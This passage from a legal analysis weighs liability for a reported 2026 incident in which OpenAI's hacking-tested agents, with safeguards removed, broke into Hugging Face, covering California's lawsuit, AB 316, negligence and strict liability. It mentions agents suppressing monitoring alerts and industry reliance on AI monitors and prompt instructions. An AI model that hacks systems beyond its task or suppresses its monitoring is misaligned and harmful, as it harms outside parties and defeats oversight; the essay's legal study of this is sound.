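Bonta's office rejects that account in the complaint, dismissing "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, refers to "OpenAI's unsafe experiments". At a press conference, Bonta said more bluntly, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

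California already barred one version of this defence. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on this section and argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

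AB 316 is narrower than that slogan, because it removes one defence without making anyone liable. A claimant still has to prove everything the underlying law requires, so LASST has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. In the clinic case, the developer and the clinic could still blame each other for the missing allergy, but not the chatbot's autonomy.

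Matthias argues that a learning machine can leave nobody responsible. AB 316 answers the practical part of this argument, because a court no longer has to accept a machine's independence as a reason to dismiss a victim's claim. But a legislature cannot make it fair to blame people for what they could not control, so the moral part remains unanswered. A legislature can only require someone to pay or stop what they are doing, which may be justified even if nobody deserves blame.

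If California's allegations are true, establishing OpenAI's moral responsibility does not require a special rule either, because the company would be like the careless engineer in Königs's example. AB 316 matters more morally when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and its agents still hurt someone.

### Negligence and foreseeable harm

Most American claims over accidental harm depend on negligence. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by that failure caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

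In 1947, the judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. A defendant should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that better containment for a test would cost $1 million and prevent an attack that has a one in ten chance of happening and would cost outsiders $50 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so it would be negligent to skip the precaution.

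Nobody can estimate these numbers for most uses of a new general-purpose model. A rough estimate is easier for OpenAI's test, because the company knew the models were good at hacking, knew it had told them to hack, and knew which safeguards it had removed. It may not have been able to predict an attack on Hugging Face specifically, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a break-in is an obvious risk when testing software that breaks into computers.

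The early signals that OpenAI mentions in its technical report are harder to judge. A signal that looks clear after an attack may have been one of thousands of ambiguous alerts beforehand, and negligence depends on what was reasonable at the time. California's case would be stronger if the state could show that someone at OpenAI saw the signals and decided to carry on.

Pusateri's point about other labs is only a partial defence. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests, so OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but a court can find a whole industry careless. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most of the industry had not adopted radios. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer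 hacking spree* that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions in prompts. A court could find these safeguards inadequate even if it accepts that they are normal practice.

In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey apply tort law to testing as well as release. They think developers face a significant legal risk if they do not take adequate precautions when they develop, store, test or deploy advanced systems, and a greater one if they fall behind the industry's leading safety practices. They also stress that it is uncertain how courts will apply existing law to AI.

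The kind of loss could matter, because courts often refuse to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby but suffered no injury or property damage. If Hugging Face's main loss was the time its staff spent investigating and repairing its systems, OpenAI might argue that the same rule applies. But the computer crime law lets the owner of a computer system recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered it, so Hugging Face would be a more natural claimant under that law than LASST.

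### Liability without carelessness

Soon after the attack, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposed a different standard. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, points out that some activities remain dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. A mining company may set a dynamite charge carefully and still throw debris somewhere unexpected. American law calls such activities ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous, and holds those who carry them out strictly liable, which means they are liable for the harm even if they were careful.

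Porcaro argues that advanced AI fits this description because its makers say that their models are getting better at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect. If so, some risk to other people's computers will always remain. Strict liability would make AI companies pay for the resulting harm, which would give them a strong reason to develop better safeguards. Judges and juries would also not need to study the latest research to decide what counts as reasonable care.

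That last advantage matters a great deal for systems built before their uses are known. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubted that anyone could set a standard of care for AI, and under strict liability a court would not need one. The developer would have to work out which precautions were worth the money.

The Hugging Face attack is an odd example for Porcaro to use in arguing for strict liability. He calls it a "perfect example" because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and did not notice its own involvement for nearly a week. That sounds like carelessness, which negligence law already covers. Pusateri's defence that all the major labs have this problem is better evidence for strict liability. If careful companies also lose control of their agents, then reasonable care is not enough, as Porcaro argues.

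Existing law may also be hard to stretch this far. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common use.

Foreseeability therefore still matters, but it concerns the danger of the activity as a whole, not what the defendant should have done about a particular accident. Porcaro concedes that the main obstacle is the lack of physical harm, since the agents took data but injured no one. He thinks courts might extend the rule, especially to cyberattacks that cause physical damage, and that state legislatures could do so more easily.

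The broadest version of the proposal could make both the company hosting a model and the person using it liable for harm from "testing or using" it. The second condition is a problem for that version because chatbots are in common use, and a clinic that shortens its notes with one is not doing anything comparable to blasting a tunnel. Testing hundreds of agents on cyberattacks with their safeguards removed is much less common. A rule limited to such tests would be easier to defend and would probably apply to only a handful of companies.

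Strict liability could also change how many tests companies run. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 that a company liable only for negligence has little reason to do less of a risky activity, because it pays nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too, so it has to consider whether the activity is worth it. This is an advantage with dynamite but could backfire with AI, because developers run these tests partly to find out how dangerous a model is. A developer that ran fewer of them might release a dangerous model without knowing it. The rule would need to cover harm after release as well, so that skipping the test did not look cheaper.

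### When nobody has deployed the model

Software companies often argue that developers should not be liable because harm depends on how someone deploys a system. Howard prefers regulating applications for the same reason.

The objection is much weaker when the harm comes from an internal test. OpenAI trained the models, chose the task, ran the computers and was the only organisation that could watch the agents. No deployer knew anything about the setting that OpenAI did not. LASST's complaint describes OpenAI as both the developer and the deployer of the AI, which seems right for dividing responsibility.

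The objection is partly right, though. The same models might have harmed nobody in a properly isolated environment, so the danger depended on how OpenAI ran them. This is a reason to regulate how companies test models rather than which models they may build. California's complaint is mostly consistent with that, because it focuses on containment, monitoring and honesty about both.

Release is also a poor dividing line between development and use. The agents that suppressed monitoring alerts were already working inside OpenAI, whose staff were using a model that the public might not see for months. A law that applies only from release does not cover such uses, even though the developer knows more about them than about anything its customers do.

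California has a law on the most advanced models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but it requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. That may help explain why Bonta turned to much older laws on nuisance and unfair competition. Those laws let him act after an attack but do not require a developer to get anyone's approval before a test.

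The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI to stop every kind of test that led to the hacking until it shows that it can conduct them "in a controlled and responsible way". This would put the burden of proof on the developer before anyone gets hurt, as the FDA does with a pump manufacturer. But the attorneys general made this demand in a letter, not a court order, and the states would have to sue to enforce it.
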